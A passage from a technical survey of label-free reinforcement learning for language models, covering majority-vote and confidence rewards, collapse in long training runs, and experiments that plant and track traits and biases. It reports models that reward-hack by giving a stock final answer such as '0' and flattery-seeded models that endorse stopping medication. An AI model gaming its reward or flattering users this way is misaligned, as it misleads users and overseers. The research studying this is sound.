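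*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), a later paper, questions whether recall and clipping are enough to explain the results. It argues that its training questions were probably new to Qwen2.5-Math, because none of their sources appear on the model's published list of training data. That is weaker evidence than a completion test, and it concerns the training questions, whereas Wu and colleagues examined the test questions. The paper also reports that clipping under random rewards makes outputs less varied, but that reducing variety isn't enough to improve accuracy. It offers a mathematical model of how random rewards could help even without recall.

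*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of this research, lists the strength of the starting model as a third explanation. It cites findings that the clipping effect is too small to carry a signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. It leaves the question open because the experiments used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens instead of questions. The outcome depended sharply on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Recall of training questions can't easily explain this, because random strings have no answers to remember. The instruction probably brought out behaviour the model already had, which some of the random updates then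 reinforced.

These explanations are compatible. Random updates can strengthen an existing tendency, which might be writing Python, recalling a solution or following an instruction. A model that random rewards don't help provides better evidence that votes carry useful information. In Shao and colleagues' tests on the AIME questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved only when trained with true answers or majority votes.

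### Gains from format and length

Training can raise a model's score without improving its reasoning by teaching it to put its answer where the checking program can find it or to finish before a length limit.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, separated these effects for Qwen2.5-3B by training it with a confidence reward on the MATH training set and then checking the correctness and format of its MATH-500 answers separately.

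| Training step | Correct, right format | Correct, wrong format | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 205 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 206 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 235 |

The official score rose by about 6 points in the first 20 steps. But the number of correct answers in any format went from 291 to 289, so the entire gain came from format. By step 40, the number had dropped to 261. (The paper says 235, apparently because its table swaps the totals for correct and incorrect answers at that step.)

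Response length mattered for Qwen3 models. In one example, Qwen3-1.7B reached the correct answer, 9/256, after about 2,900 tokens. It then looked for another way to check its work and hit the 3,072-token limit before giving a final answer. After 40 steps of training to reduce token entropy, it solved the problem in a few lines.

Qwen3-4B's results with the same reward fit this explanation. After 60 steps, its MATH-500 score rose from 59.1% to 79.8%. On AIME 2025, where it could write up to 20,480 tokens, its score fell from 50.0% to 38.5%, a difference of only three or four questions.

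Models that already follow instructions well have less to gain. Zhang and colleagues tested three confidence rewards on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and all three lowered its MATH-500 score from the first measurement onward. They also blended the parameters of a base model with those of its instruction-tuned version and trained the blends with self-certainty. Blends with up to 15% of the instruction-tuned model improved, while one with 20% barely did. They attribute this to entropy, since models with less varied output improved less. But blends closer to the instruction-tuned model may also have been better at following the format, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of entropy.

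*No Free Lunch* compares each trained model with its own starting point, so it doesn't show whether training on true answers would have worked better. Gains from labelled training can also come from format. When Wu and colleagues removed the official chat template, the standard wrapping around a user's message, untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much higher on MATH-500. Most of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model up to this level.

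The wording of the prompt can also have a large effect. Shao and colleagues found that a prompt containing lorem ipsum placeholder text raised the same model's score from 49.4% to 68.8% before any training, almost as much as random rewards did.

Scoring software can also affect the measured gain. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much of the gain from labelled training on other subjects comes from answer format. It reports that if Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code extracts an answer to a multiple-choice question that isn't a letter from A to E, the code looks for one elsewhere in the response. A program without this step could mark the same response wrong, which would make later training on format look more valuable.

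### Weak starting models

If label-free training mainly brings out what a model can already do, it should work poorly on weak models. Roy and colleagues compared training with and without labels on Qwen2.5 base models of four sizes. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy in per cent. CuMa is their own method.

| Model size | Before training | True answers | TTRL | Intuitor | CuMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
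| 0.5B | 23.4 | 33.8 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 32.8 |
| 1.5B | 3.8 | 57.4 | 53.6 | 47.0 | 54.2 |
| 3B | 54.2 | 64.4 | 63.8 | 59.6 | 64.4 |
| 7B | 58.2 | 73.8 | 73.6 | 72.2 | 74.0 |

For the 3B and 7B models, training on voted answers came within a point of training on true answers. Labels clearly helped the 0.5B model, which gained 10.4 points with true answers but dropped to zero with voting, as described earlier.

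The 1.5B model's gain of about 50 points on MATH-500 is misleading, because much of it probably came from better answer formatting. The model started at 3.8%, far below the smaller model's 23.4%, yet it solved 55.3% of the easier GSM8K problems, so it had probably been failing to present its MATH-500 answers correctly.

Results on other tests varied more. GPQA asks difficult multiple-choice science questions with four options, so guessing gives about 25%. The 7B model started at 27.8%. It rose to 37.9% with true answers and 31.3% with TTRL, but fell to 27.3% with Intuitor. A model close to guessing has few reliable majorities to learn from, which may explain why true answers helped more here. With TTRL, the 0.5B model fell to 7.6%, well below the guessing rate, so it must often have failed to give a usable choice.

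Training with Intuitor raised the 3B model's MATH-500 score by 5.4 points but cut its score on GSM8K, an easier mathematics test, from 73.3% to 26.6%. Training with true answers also lowered the GSM8K score, to 66.5%, while TTRL raised it slightly to 74.6%.

Roy and colleagues traced the 0.5B model's failure to problems that were too hard for it. Its MATH-500 score fell as they added harder problems to its training set, and it had nearly collapsed by the fourth of the five difficulty levels. CuMa therefore begins with the easiest problems and gradually moves to harder ones. It also adds problems that a language model wrote for each level, and keeps the rule, described earlier, of skipping questions without any agreement.

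With CuMa, the 0.5B model reached 32.8% on MATH-500, one point short of training with true answers. Removing the skipping rule reduced the score to 30.7%, removing the extra problems reduced it to 24.5%, and removing the easy-to-hard order reduced it to 20.1%. But on GPQA, CuMa lowered the model's score from 28.8% to 22.7%. The method doesn't need answers, but someone still has to sort the problems by difficulty and supply examples of each level.

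## Long training runs: when rising reward stops meaning rising accuracy

In the comparisons so far, training on majority votes often did about as well as training on true answers, but many of those runs were short. Shao and colleagues, for example, stopped after 300 steps. In longer runs, the reward usually keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall. This stage, known as collapse, has occurred with several models, rewards and data sets, though not with some small or easy training sets.

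### The rise and the fall

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition-style math problems. Each step used 64 problems with eight rollouts each, so one pass through the set took about 270 steps. One run rewarded answers that matched the majority vote, and another rewarded answers that matched the true answer. On three sets of competition problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023), the vote-trained model at first matched or beat the model trained on true answers. Later, its vote reward kept rising while its reward accuracy and test scores fell.

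To check whether poor settings were to blame, He and colleagues varied four of them for each of five label-free rewards. With voting, training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts per problem and within 220 steps with 16, but lasted the full pass with eight or fewer. They explain that although a larger vote depends less on chance, it also strengthens the signal in favour of the majority answer, right or wrong, and so speeds up convergence.

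The number of problems per update mattered even more. When the model updated on one problem at a time instead of all 64 together, training collapsed within 20 steps. He and colleagues attribute the collapse to outdated rewards, because the later updates in each step use votes from an earlier version of the model. But 20 steps contain up to 1,280 updates, so the number of updates may partly explain why training collapsed so quickly.

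A KL penalty with β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Combining the most stable settings delayed it to around step 1,000, or roughly four passes through the data. He et al. conclude that the pattern may reflect a fundamental limit rather than an engineering problem. Their tests make a simple tuning error an unlikely cause for this model. The convergence theorem doesn't prove that the limit is fundamental, because it predicts that the answers to each question will become unanimous, not that scores on new questions will fall.

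Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training on votes about doubled the model's average accuracy on held-out competition problems. On DAPO, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while a run trained on true answers kept improving slowly. The vote-trained model's peak score was 75% of that run's final score. The vote reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped just as accuracy dropped. On the easier MATH set, the collapse came only after more than two passes through the data. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports that the accuracy of the votes themselves fell sharply on MATH for Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base.

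Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set that Shafayat and colleagues used, so they could stop training near the peak by checking accuracy on 1% of DAPO, or about 170 problems. This check takes little effort, but it requires true answers for those problems.

### How different rewards fail

After collapse, the model in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a stranger example from Qwen2.5-3B, trained with majority votes on science questions. At step 846, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave "0" as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered "0". All the rollouts agreed, so each earned the full reward. In these two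 cases, at least, the model could still reason correctly, but its final answer no longer depended on that reasoning.

He and colleagues compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, tuning the settings separately for each, and the failures differed. Performance declined most slowly with voting and self-certainty, and did not collapse within one pass through the training data. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made answers shorter and shorter. The two entropy rewards, token entropy and average log-probability, led to repetitive text. Both failures match the weaknesses of these formulas described earlier.

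How training fails also depends on the starting model. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which already wrote long chains of reasoning, on 6,753 programming problems. They tested self-certainty, the two entropy rewards and the gap between the top two probabilities. With all four, the average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. Responses in a run with true rewards still averaged about 5,300 tokens. Responses also became more repetitive, but the drop in length was the larger change, even with the entropy rewards that had led He and colleagues' model to pad its answers. Long reasoning probably contains many points where the next word is uncertain, so shortening it would raise average confidence.

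These rewards helped at first. On LiveCodeBench, the model trained with token entropy scored 16.6% at step 30, compared with 15.4% for the labelled run at step 100. The model trained with self-certainty had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. Responses were limited to 8,192 tokens and the early ones came close to that, so some of the initial gain may have come from finishing within the limit. With about twice that limit, the labelled run scored 17.9% at step 80, compared with 14.7% for the best confidence reward. Jin and colleagues also found that training with self-certainty and then switching to true rewards did not work significantly better than using true rewards from the start.

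### Three measures of error in the reward

Reward accuracy counts errors but does not show what kind they are. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating System Bias in Self-Rewarding RL*, use three measures to separate their effects. Let $r_i$ be the reward for rollout i in a group of G, $r_i^*$ the reward based on the true answer, and $\tilde r_i$ the reward that the model's own vote would give. The first two measures are

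$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}|r_i - r_i^*| \qquad\qquad \rho_{\text{selfbias}} = 1-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}|r_i - \tilde r_i|$$

The noise rate, $\rho_{\text{noise}}$, is the average size of the error. With rewards of 0 and 1, it equals 1 minus the reward accuracy. The self-feedback rate, $\rho_{\text{selfbias}}$, measures how closely the reward follows the model's own answers. With majority voting, it is always 1.

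The third measure compares two kinds of error. Under-reward (FN) is the total reward that rollouts should have received but did not, and over-reward (FP) is the total they received but should not have. If a is the share of correct rollouts, flipping rewards at random would give a ratio of a/(1 − a) between the two. The symmetry measure is the difference from that ratio:

$$\rho_{\text{symbias}} = \frac{\text{FN}}{\text{FP}} - \frac{a}{1-a}$$

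In the earlier remainder example, the vote gives seven of eight rollouts the wrong reward, so the noise rate is 0.875. Two correct rollouts lose a reward and five wrong ones gain one, so the measure is 2/5 − 2/6 = +0.07. If we add a second question that all eight rollouts answer correctly, the errors stay the same, but 10 of 16 rollouts are now correct, so the measure becomes 2/5 − 10/6 = −1.27. A negative value means more over-reward than random errors would produce. With voting, the measure can't be negative for a single question with a wrong vote, so negative values appear only when the counts cover several questions.

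Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on newly generated arithmetic problems, adding controlled noise to the true rewards. More noise slowed learning and lowered the final score, and enough of it caused collapse. At the same noise level, over-reward, which reinforces wrong answers, did more harm than under-reward, which weakens the push toward correct ones. Tying rewards more closely to the model's preferred answer strengthened correct updates when that answer was right and harmful updates when it was wrong. With ordinary label-free rewards on the same problems, noise rose quickly during training and the errors shifted toward over-reward.

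They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy over eight attempts and how often at least one of the eight was correct.

| Reward | Average accuracy (%) | At least one correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| True answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Answer's share of the vote | 27.1 | 31.6 |
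| Model as judge | 13.4 | 22.5 |

Voting raised average accuracy by 7.3 points but lowered the chance of finding a correct answer in eight attempts by 7.7 points. Training on true answers did not cause this drop. The model trained by voting had become more reliable on problems it could often solve, but had lost some correct answers that it used to find occasionally.

Rewarding each answer by its share of the vote did worse than a plain vote, even though Tan and colleagues prove that such graded rewards are closer to the truth when the vote is wrong and the correct answer comes second. The proof concerns a single group of rollouts, so it doesn't cover errors that build up during training. The remedy they propose combines the judgements of several models.

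### Repeated rounds of pseudo-labels

Accumulating noise may also limit methods that train in separate rounds. Yu and colleagues, who compared task sets grown with and without seeds, also report results from repeated training with a method called EasyRL. Average scores on mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.1 after the first round to 40.3 after the third for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and from 45.3 to 50.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Further rounds brought only small gains or losses, and Yu and colleagues attribute this to noise from earlier pseudo-labels.

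*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced EasyRL, shows that the method is only partly label-free. Training starts with 2,000 easier problems with true answers, which stay in the training data in every round. The model then labels 18,000 harder problems, accepting those on which its answers agree and leaving the most uncertain ones for later. Later rounds therefore use harder problems, so accumulated noise is not the only possible reason for the decline.

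The score changes are also small enough that a few questions can account for much of them. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, about 2 of the 3.2 points gained between the first and third rounds came from AIME 2024, where the model went from one correct answer out of 30 to four. A slight drop in a later round could come from one or two questions, so the evidence for a plateau is stronger than the evidence for a decline.

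### One problem at a time

He et al. tested whether training corrects a model's mistakes or only makes its already likely answers more likely. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 random problems from MATH-500, for 100 steps per problem. The reward was the average log-probability of a response rather than a vote. During training they checked the greedy answer, which the model gives when it always chooses the most probable next token.

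On 22 of the 25 problems, training made the model more confident without changing whether its greedy answer was right. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. With so few problems, the true rate of such changes could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but training clearly strengthened an existing preference in most cases.

The outcome seemed to depend on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct. This rollout can differ from the greedy answer, because choosing the likeliest token at each step doesn't always produce the response with the highest average log-probability. On the two problems that improved, the highest-reward rollout was usually correct even though the greedy answer started out wrong. On the one that got worse, the highest-reward rollout kept switching between right and wrong. So even when training corrected the greedy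 answer, it relied on a preference the model already had.

In the earlier experiment, training on any of six other problems corrected the model's answers to two unseen ones, the same two that improved here. The model already tended to give its correct responses to these two a high score, so a general increase in confidence may have been enough to correct its greedy answers. The experiment shows that training on one problem can correct answers to another, but not how often this happens when the model doesn't already favour its correct responses.

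### Small training sets

Collapse also depends on the size of the training set. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with voting on random subsets of DAPO, for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Training collapsed on every set of 512 to 16,384 problems, but not on the sets of 32 or 128. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, 32 problems never caused collapse and 512 always did. The runs with the most repetition were therefore the safest, since the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest.

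Training on the test questions gave a similar result. With the 40 problems of AMC 2023 as the training set, accuracy on those problems rose and then held steady, and accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved. This may help explain the stable gains reported for methods such as TTRL, which train on small benchmarks.

He et al. suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model's answers to those problems without changing its general behaviour. In support, they report that the KL divergence from the starting model reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. But they measured it on the training problems, so it doesn't directly show how much the model changed elsewhere. The stable scores on other benchmarks are better evidence, though they don't explain why the change was limited to the training problems.

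Shafayat and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. A problem stops affecting training once all its rollouts agree, and with 30 or 40 problems the model soon reaches this point. With thousands, the model keeps meeting problems on which its rollouts disagree, and giving them all the same stock answer becomes an easier way to earn rewards than reaching agreement on each one separately. The two explanations are compatible, and neither team tested them against each other.

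The difficulty of the problems seems to matter as well as their number. Shafayat and colleagues also trained on the third of DAPO where the starting model's votes agreed most, roughly 5,800 problems, and saw no collapse in three passes. He and colleagues had seen collapse with 512 random problems, though the models and settings differed.

Training was also more stable, with about the same accuracy, when Shafayat and colleagues took all the labels from the starting model's votes and never updated them. With fixed labels, a stock answer earns a reward only if it won the original vote, but the labels still contain the starting model's mistakes.

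### Why wrong votes can still help

He et al. then chose 32 DAPO problems on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong and had over 40% of the votes. In the first steps of training, the majority answer happened to be right on one or two problems. After 100 steps, it was consistently wrong on all 32, yet training did not collapse, and scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved.

A purely local change could explain why training on wrong answers did no harm elsewhere, but not why it helped. The model may have learned a better format or become more concise, as in some of the earlier comparisons. Shao et al. also found large gains from rewarding wrong answers with another Qwen model. He et al. did not include a run with random rewards, which would have shown whether the votes contributed anything.

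*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* explains such gains by looking at all the problems in a batch together. Each update adds up the pushes from many problems, and a problem's own push accounts for less than 1% of the change in its output at typical batch sizes. If the wrong votes push in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out, while the pushes from correct votes have something in common and add up. Let R be the size of the misdirected part of the update, relative to the update that true answers would give. The paper shows that

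$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

Here B is the number of problems, and ε is the share with wrong votes. The terms $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the individual errors and the true-answer updates, respectively. Across problems, $\rho_e$ measures how far the errors point the same way, and $\rho_g$ measures this for the true-answer updates.

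Suppose 30% of votes are wrong, errors and true updates have the same typical size, and $\rho_g$ is 0.022, close to the value measured for Qwen3-4B-Base on problems with correct votes. If the errors are unrelated ($\rho_e = 0$), R is 0.21 with 256 problems and 0.02 with 25,600. If the errors are as closely related as the true updates ($\rho_e = \rho_g$), R is 0.35 with 256 problems and doesn't fall below 0.30 at any batch size.

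Measurements support the idea. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, yet the combined update was expected to increase the reward for correct answers on 82% of them. In a separate test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the researchers flipped about 20% of the true rewards. When the flips were random, the average update had a directional similarity of about 1 to the update from true rewards. When the flips followed a rule based on response length, the similarity fell to 0.29.

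Randomly flipping each reward with probability ε still shrinks the expected update to 1 − 2ε of its original size, so a 30% flip rate leaves 40% of it. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that noise slows learning.

The length test matters for whether training amplifies biases, because a mistake peculiar to one problem may cancel out, but a preference for long answers, a fixed phrase or a common misconception can push the same way on many problems. A stock answer like "0" is an extreme case. Voting works on varied mathematics problems because unrelated mistakes cancel out, so it offers little protection against a bias that runs through the whole training set.

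The evidence covers only short runs. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* reports training results for one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, over 20 steps. During nine of those steps, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. After all 20, the accuracy of a 64-rollout vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with rewards based on votes, but to 84.5% with rewards based on true answers.

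The paper also predicts that errors will build up when a model trains repeatedly on the same problems, but He et al. trained a model on 32 wrongly labelled problems for 600 steps and it did not collapse. Perhaps the votes became unanimous and the updates shrank before much damage was done.

The two papers also differ on fixed labels. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* finds that fixed votes, taken from the starting model, are nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produce much less of the update that true answers would give. Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed votes worked about as well as fresh ones over a full run. A weaker update at each step may be an acceptable tradeoff for avoiding collapse later.

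### Collapse as a test of the starting model

He et al. propose a diagnostic called the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% when majority votes set the rewards. Reward accuracy can fall that low only if nearly all rollouts agree on wrong answers, because a wrong answer that loses the vote gets a reward of 0, which counts as accurate. Models that collapse later should be better candidates for training with true answers.

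They tested this on seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. To save time, they used settings that speed up collapse, and the models collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. Models that collapsed later generally gained more on AIME 2024 when trained separately with true answers. The Model Collapse Step predicted these gains better than the difference between a model's accuracy in one attempt and in 256. They estimate that measuring it also took 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training with true answers.

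The evidence comes from only seven models, and their steps fall into two groups, 22 or below and 112 or above. The test could therefore separate weak candidates from strong ones well without reliably ranking similar models. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, some of which Qwen models may have memorised.

Larger models collapsed sooner in two comparisons. Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed before Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the 8-billion-parameter version of OctoThinker, a Llama-based model, collapsed about 40 steps before the 3-billion-parameter version. He et al. suggest that larger models are more sensitive to noisy rewards, but two comparisons among small models are not enough to establish a trend or predict how frontier systems would behave.

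He and colleagues say the Model Collapse Step requires no true answers, but they define it using reward accuracy, which does. A sudden jump in the vote reward might serve as a substitute, since Shafayat and colleagues saw one just as accuracy fell. But He and colleagues did not test whether it would rank models equally well.

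## Experiments that plant a bias and follow it

Testing whether training amplifies a bias requires measuring the bias itself after each round, because accuracy scores can't show whether it grew. The most controlled tests give a model a new trait, such as superstition or a habit of flattery, and then train it repeatedly on its own output. These tests use imitation or preference pairs instead of a majority-vote or confidence reward, so they are only indirect evidence about label-free reinforcement learning.

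### Seven planted traits

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) planted seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, flattery, contempt for humanity, pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA, and reckless financial advice, which they call "misalignment". "Idempotent" in the title means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.

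In each run, the researchers fine-tuned an initial model on a small set of model-written responses that displayed the trait. This seed model then answered everyday questions about work, health and personal dilemmas. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the initial model to imitate those answers, had it answer more questions, and repeated the cycle. Because every cycle restarted from the initial model, the trait could pass from one model to the next only through the answers.

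GPT-4o-mini scored each model's responses to 12 questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. If s(M) is the score of model M, a run counts as amplification when

$$\max_{j \ge 4}\left[s(M_j) - s(M_{\text{seed}})\right] \ge 15$$

where $M_j$ is the model after cycle j. Roe and colleagues chose 15 points to stay above the noise in the scoring. A brief peak after the fourth cycle would count under this rule, but a steady rise of 14 points would not. Nor could a seed model that already scored above 85 ever qualify.

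Most traits faded or held steady, and the exceptions depended on small details of the setup. Superstitious optimism grew in Qwen3-4B-Instruct when it was planted with 24 seed examples and each cycle used 30 or 40 new responses. With 26 seed examples, the trait had almost vanished by the sixth cycle. Using more responses per cycle made a trait more stable but did not strengthen it. With 250 or 1,000 responses, the bliss score stayed roughly level.

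In a second set of experiments, Roe and colleagues used free-form documents instead of answers, to imitate how AI-written web pages can end up in later training data. They ran 270 trials with three of the traits on Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, and only 12 (4.4%) showed amplification. With Qwen3-32B, bliss and reckless advice grew in some runs with 30 documents per cycle, but held steady or faded with 50.

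The researchers also repeated the chat runs that had amplified, changing only the random numbers used in sampling and training. With the original seed model, 43 of 170 repeats amplified again. When they retrained the seed model as well, only one of 170 did. Much of that drop reflects the difficulty of planting the trait. For hopelessness, 14 seed examples gave a score of around 5, 16 gave around 40, and 18 gave over 80. Retrained seed models often failed to pick up the trait at all, so there was nothing to amplify. The repeats with the original seed model are therefore a fairer test of whether amplification is luck, and their results varied widely by trait, from none of 20 amplifying for superstitious optimism to 20 of 30 for hopelessness.

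### Preference training and restarts

Roe and colleagues then replaced imitation with direct preference optimisation. In each pair, the latest model's response was automatically labelled as preferred and the initial model's as rejected, without anyone judging them. This simulates users who always prefer the newest model's style, and every pair trains the model toward whatever trait distinguishes the latest model from the initial one.

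In the main version, each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights. Bliss and superstitious optimism grew in Qwen3-4B-Instruct across a wide range of settings, and in some runs reached the top of the scale. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, and reckless advice barely grew. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly stopped growing. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large set of pairs, and its score stopped rising after the second cycle.

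The bias grew reliably only when training both used preference pairs and carried the weights forward. Qwen3-4B-Instruct showed no amplification when it was trained on its own documents with the weights carried forward but without preference pairs.

The mathematics suggests that restarts work for a practical reason. If training on pairs ran to its optimum, the new model would be

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

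where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the models that supply the preferred and rejected responses, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model from which the cycle starts. Take one response with the trait and one without it, and let D be the difference between their log-odds in the current model and in the initial model. A cycle that carries weights forward multiplies D by 1 + 1/β, and a cycle that restarts multiplies it by 1/β. With β = 0.1, these factors are 11 and 10, so restarts would hardly help.

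Restarting from the initial model helped in the experiment because each cycle was short, usually a single pass through 40 to 160 pairs, and stopped far from the optimum. If one cycle can add about 10 points to a trait's score, five cycles that build on one another could add 50, while five that restart would each end about 10 points above the initial model. Restarting limits the increase to what one cycle can add, and a longer cycle could add more.

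### What amplification did to the text

As a trait grew, responses usually became less coherent. In the run with 24 seed examples of superstitious optimism, the final responses were mostly strings of lucky emojis, and GPT-4o-mini gave them close to the maximum score for the trait. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, seeded with hopelessness, ended up repeating "I'm sorry". Some of the measured amplification therefore comes from responses losing their other content. A string of emojis may score higher for superstition than a paragraph of superstitious advice, even though it is less likely to mislead anyone.

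Roe and colleagues regard this trade-off as a natural safeguard, because a strongly amplified trait tends to ruin the model. But some models seeded with flattery stayed fluent while they praised plans such as stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. Preference training amplified traits most reliably and produced the least obvious warning signs. It left many models fairly coherent, although their sentences became much shorter. In those runs, the number of plausible next tokens rose along with the trait, which suggests that the models were expressing it in new ways, not just repeating a phrase.

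### Biases the model already had

Unlike a planted trait, a gender stereotype is usually in the initial model already. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, followed such stereotypes in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They first trained the model on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions, and then had it write new biographies for further training. In one version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so nearly half of the text was still human-written. In the other, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three real examples.

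To measure bias, the researchers gave the model held-out biographies and asked it to choose between the person's real profession and a fixed alternative. If $a_{c,m}$ and $a_{c,f}$ are its accuracy on men and women in profession c, the overall gap is

$$G = \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c}\left(a_{c,m} - a_{c,f}\right)^2}$$

The table shows this gap in percentage points.

| Text in later rounds | Weights | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
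|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies | Carried forward | 13.18 | 12.57 | 11.31 | 12.44 | 12.57 | – |
| Continued openings | Carried forward | 13.18 | 15.84 | 15.37 | 15.90 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| Continued openings | Restarted | 13.18 | 17.51 | 17.40 | 14.15 | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| Written from examples | Carried forward | 13.18 | 16.36 | 18.82 | 15.64 | 13.93 | 13.45 |
| Written from examples | Restarted | 13.18 | 16.39 | 16.44 | 18.15 | 19.66 | 18.90 |

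The gap rose with every kind of model-written text but not with further training on human text, so the model's own writing probably caused the increase. The gap did not always keep rising. When the model continued openings and training restarted each round, almost the whole increase came in the first round. When the model wrote biographies from examples and its weights were carried forward, the gap peaked in the second round and then fell nearly to its starting level.

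Squaring gives the largest gaps the most weight, and two professions account for about two-thirds of the rise in the squared gap in the run that ended at 19.38. When choosing between "nurse" and "physician", the model was 9 percentage points more likely to recognise a female nurse than a male one at the start of that run, and 43 points more likely by the end. When the choice was between "attorney" and "paralegal", it was more likely to recognise male attorneys than female ones, and that gap grew from 21 to 49 points.

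Other professions moved less consistently. Proskurina and colleagues list interior designers as an example of amplification, but that gap rose from 30 points to 49 in round 4, then fell to 21 in round 5. The gap for fashion models changed direction twice. The results don't include the spread across repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of this movement is chance.

The paper mainly argues that bias grows before general ability declines. The runs with restarts support this best. With continued openings, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 42.1% to 39.1%, while the gender gap rose by almost 5 points. When the weights carried forward, MMLU accuracy fell to 32.1%, but it also fell to 34.6% with human-written biographies. Most of that decline therefore came from training repeatedly on biographies, whether people or the model wrote them.

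Political slant grew in a similar experiment with GPT-2, a much older model. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned it on 1,518 US news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centre and right-leaning outlets. Each model then rewrote the collection by continuing the original articles in blocks of 64 tokens, and the next model trained on the result. A classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning before any fine-tuning. The share rose to 53.7% after training on the balanced human articles and peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation of synthetic training.

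The output was slanted even though the seed data was balanced, so the slant must have come largely from GPT-2 itself. The seeds still mattered, because the model became more centrist over the generations when the first training set contained only centre articles. The classifier learned from human articles and was very accurate on them, but it may be less reliable on the repetitive text that GPT-2 produced in later generations.

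Taori and Hashimoto studied the same kind of feedback in 2022. In their photographs of activities such as cooking, the human labels named a woman about 70% of the time, but the first image model they trained predicted a woman 90% of the time. After 16 rounds of feedback, the figure was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and 95% when it supplied half. Most of the distortion therefore appeared in the first model, before any feedback. For activities that leaned male, predictions shifted further toward men in the same way.

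Their results show no increase in toxic language. In the data, 23% of the sentence endings were toxic, compared with 14.5% of those written by the first GPT-2 model. After 13 rounds, the figure was still 14.5% with ordinary sampling and had fallen to 11.5% with beam search. Beam search therefore widened the gap with the data by making the text less toxic. It also increased repetition, as the average number of quotation marks per text rose from 2.5 to 5.7. With sampling, that average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

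### Self-preference without training

A bias can also build up without any change to the model's weights. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied self-refinement, in which a model criticises its own answer, revises it, and keeps the revision only if the model scores it higher than the previous version. The paper defines self-bias as the model's average score for its own work minus the true score.

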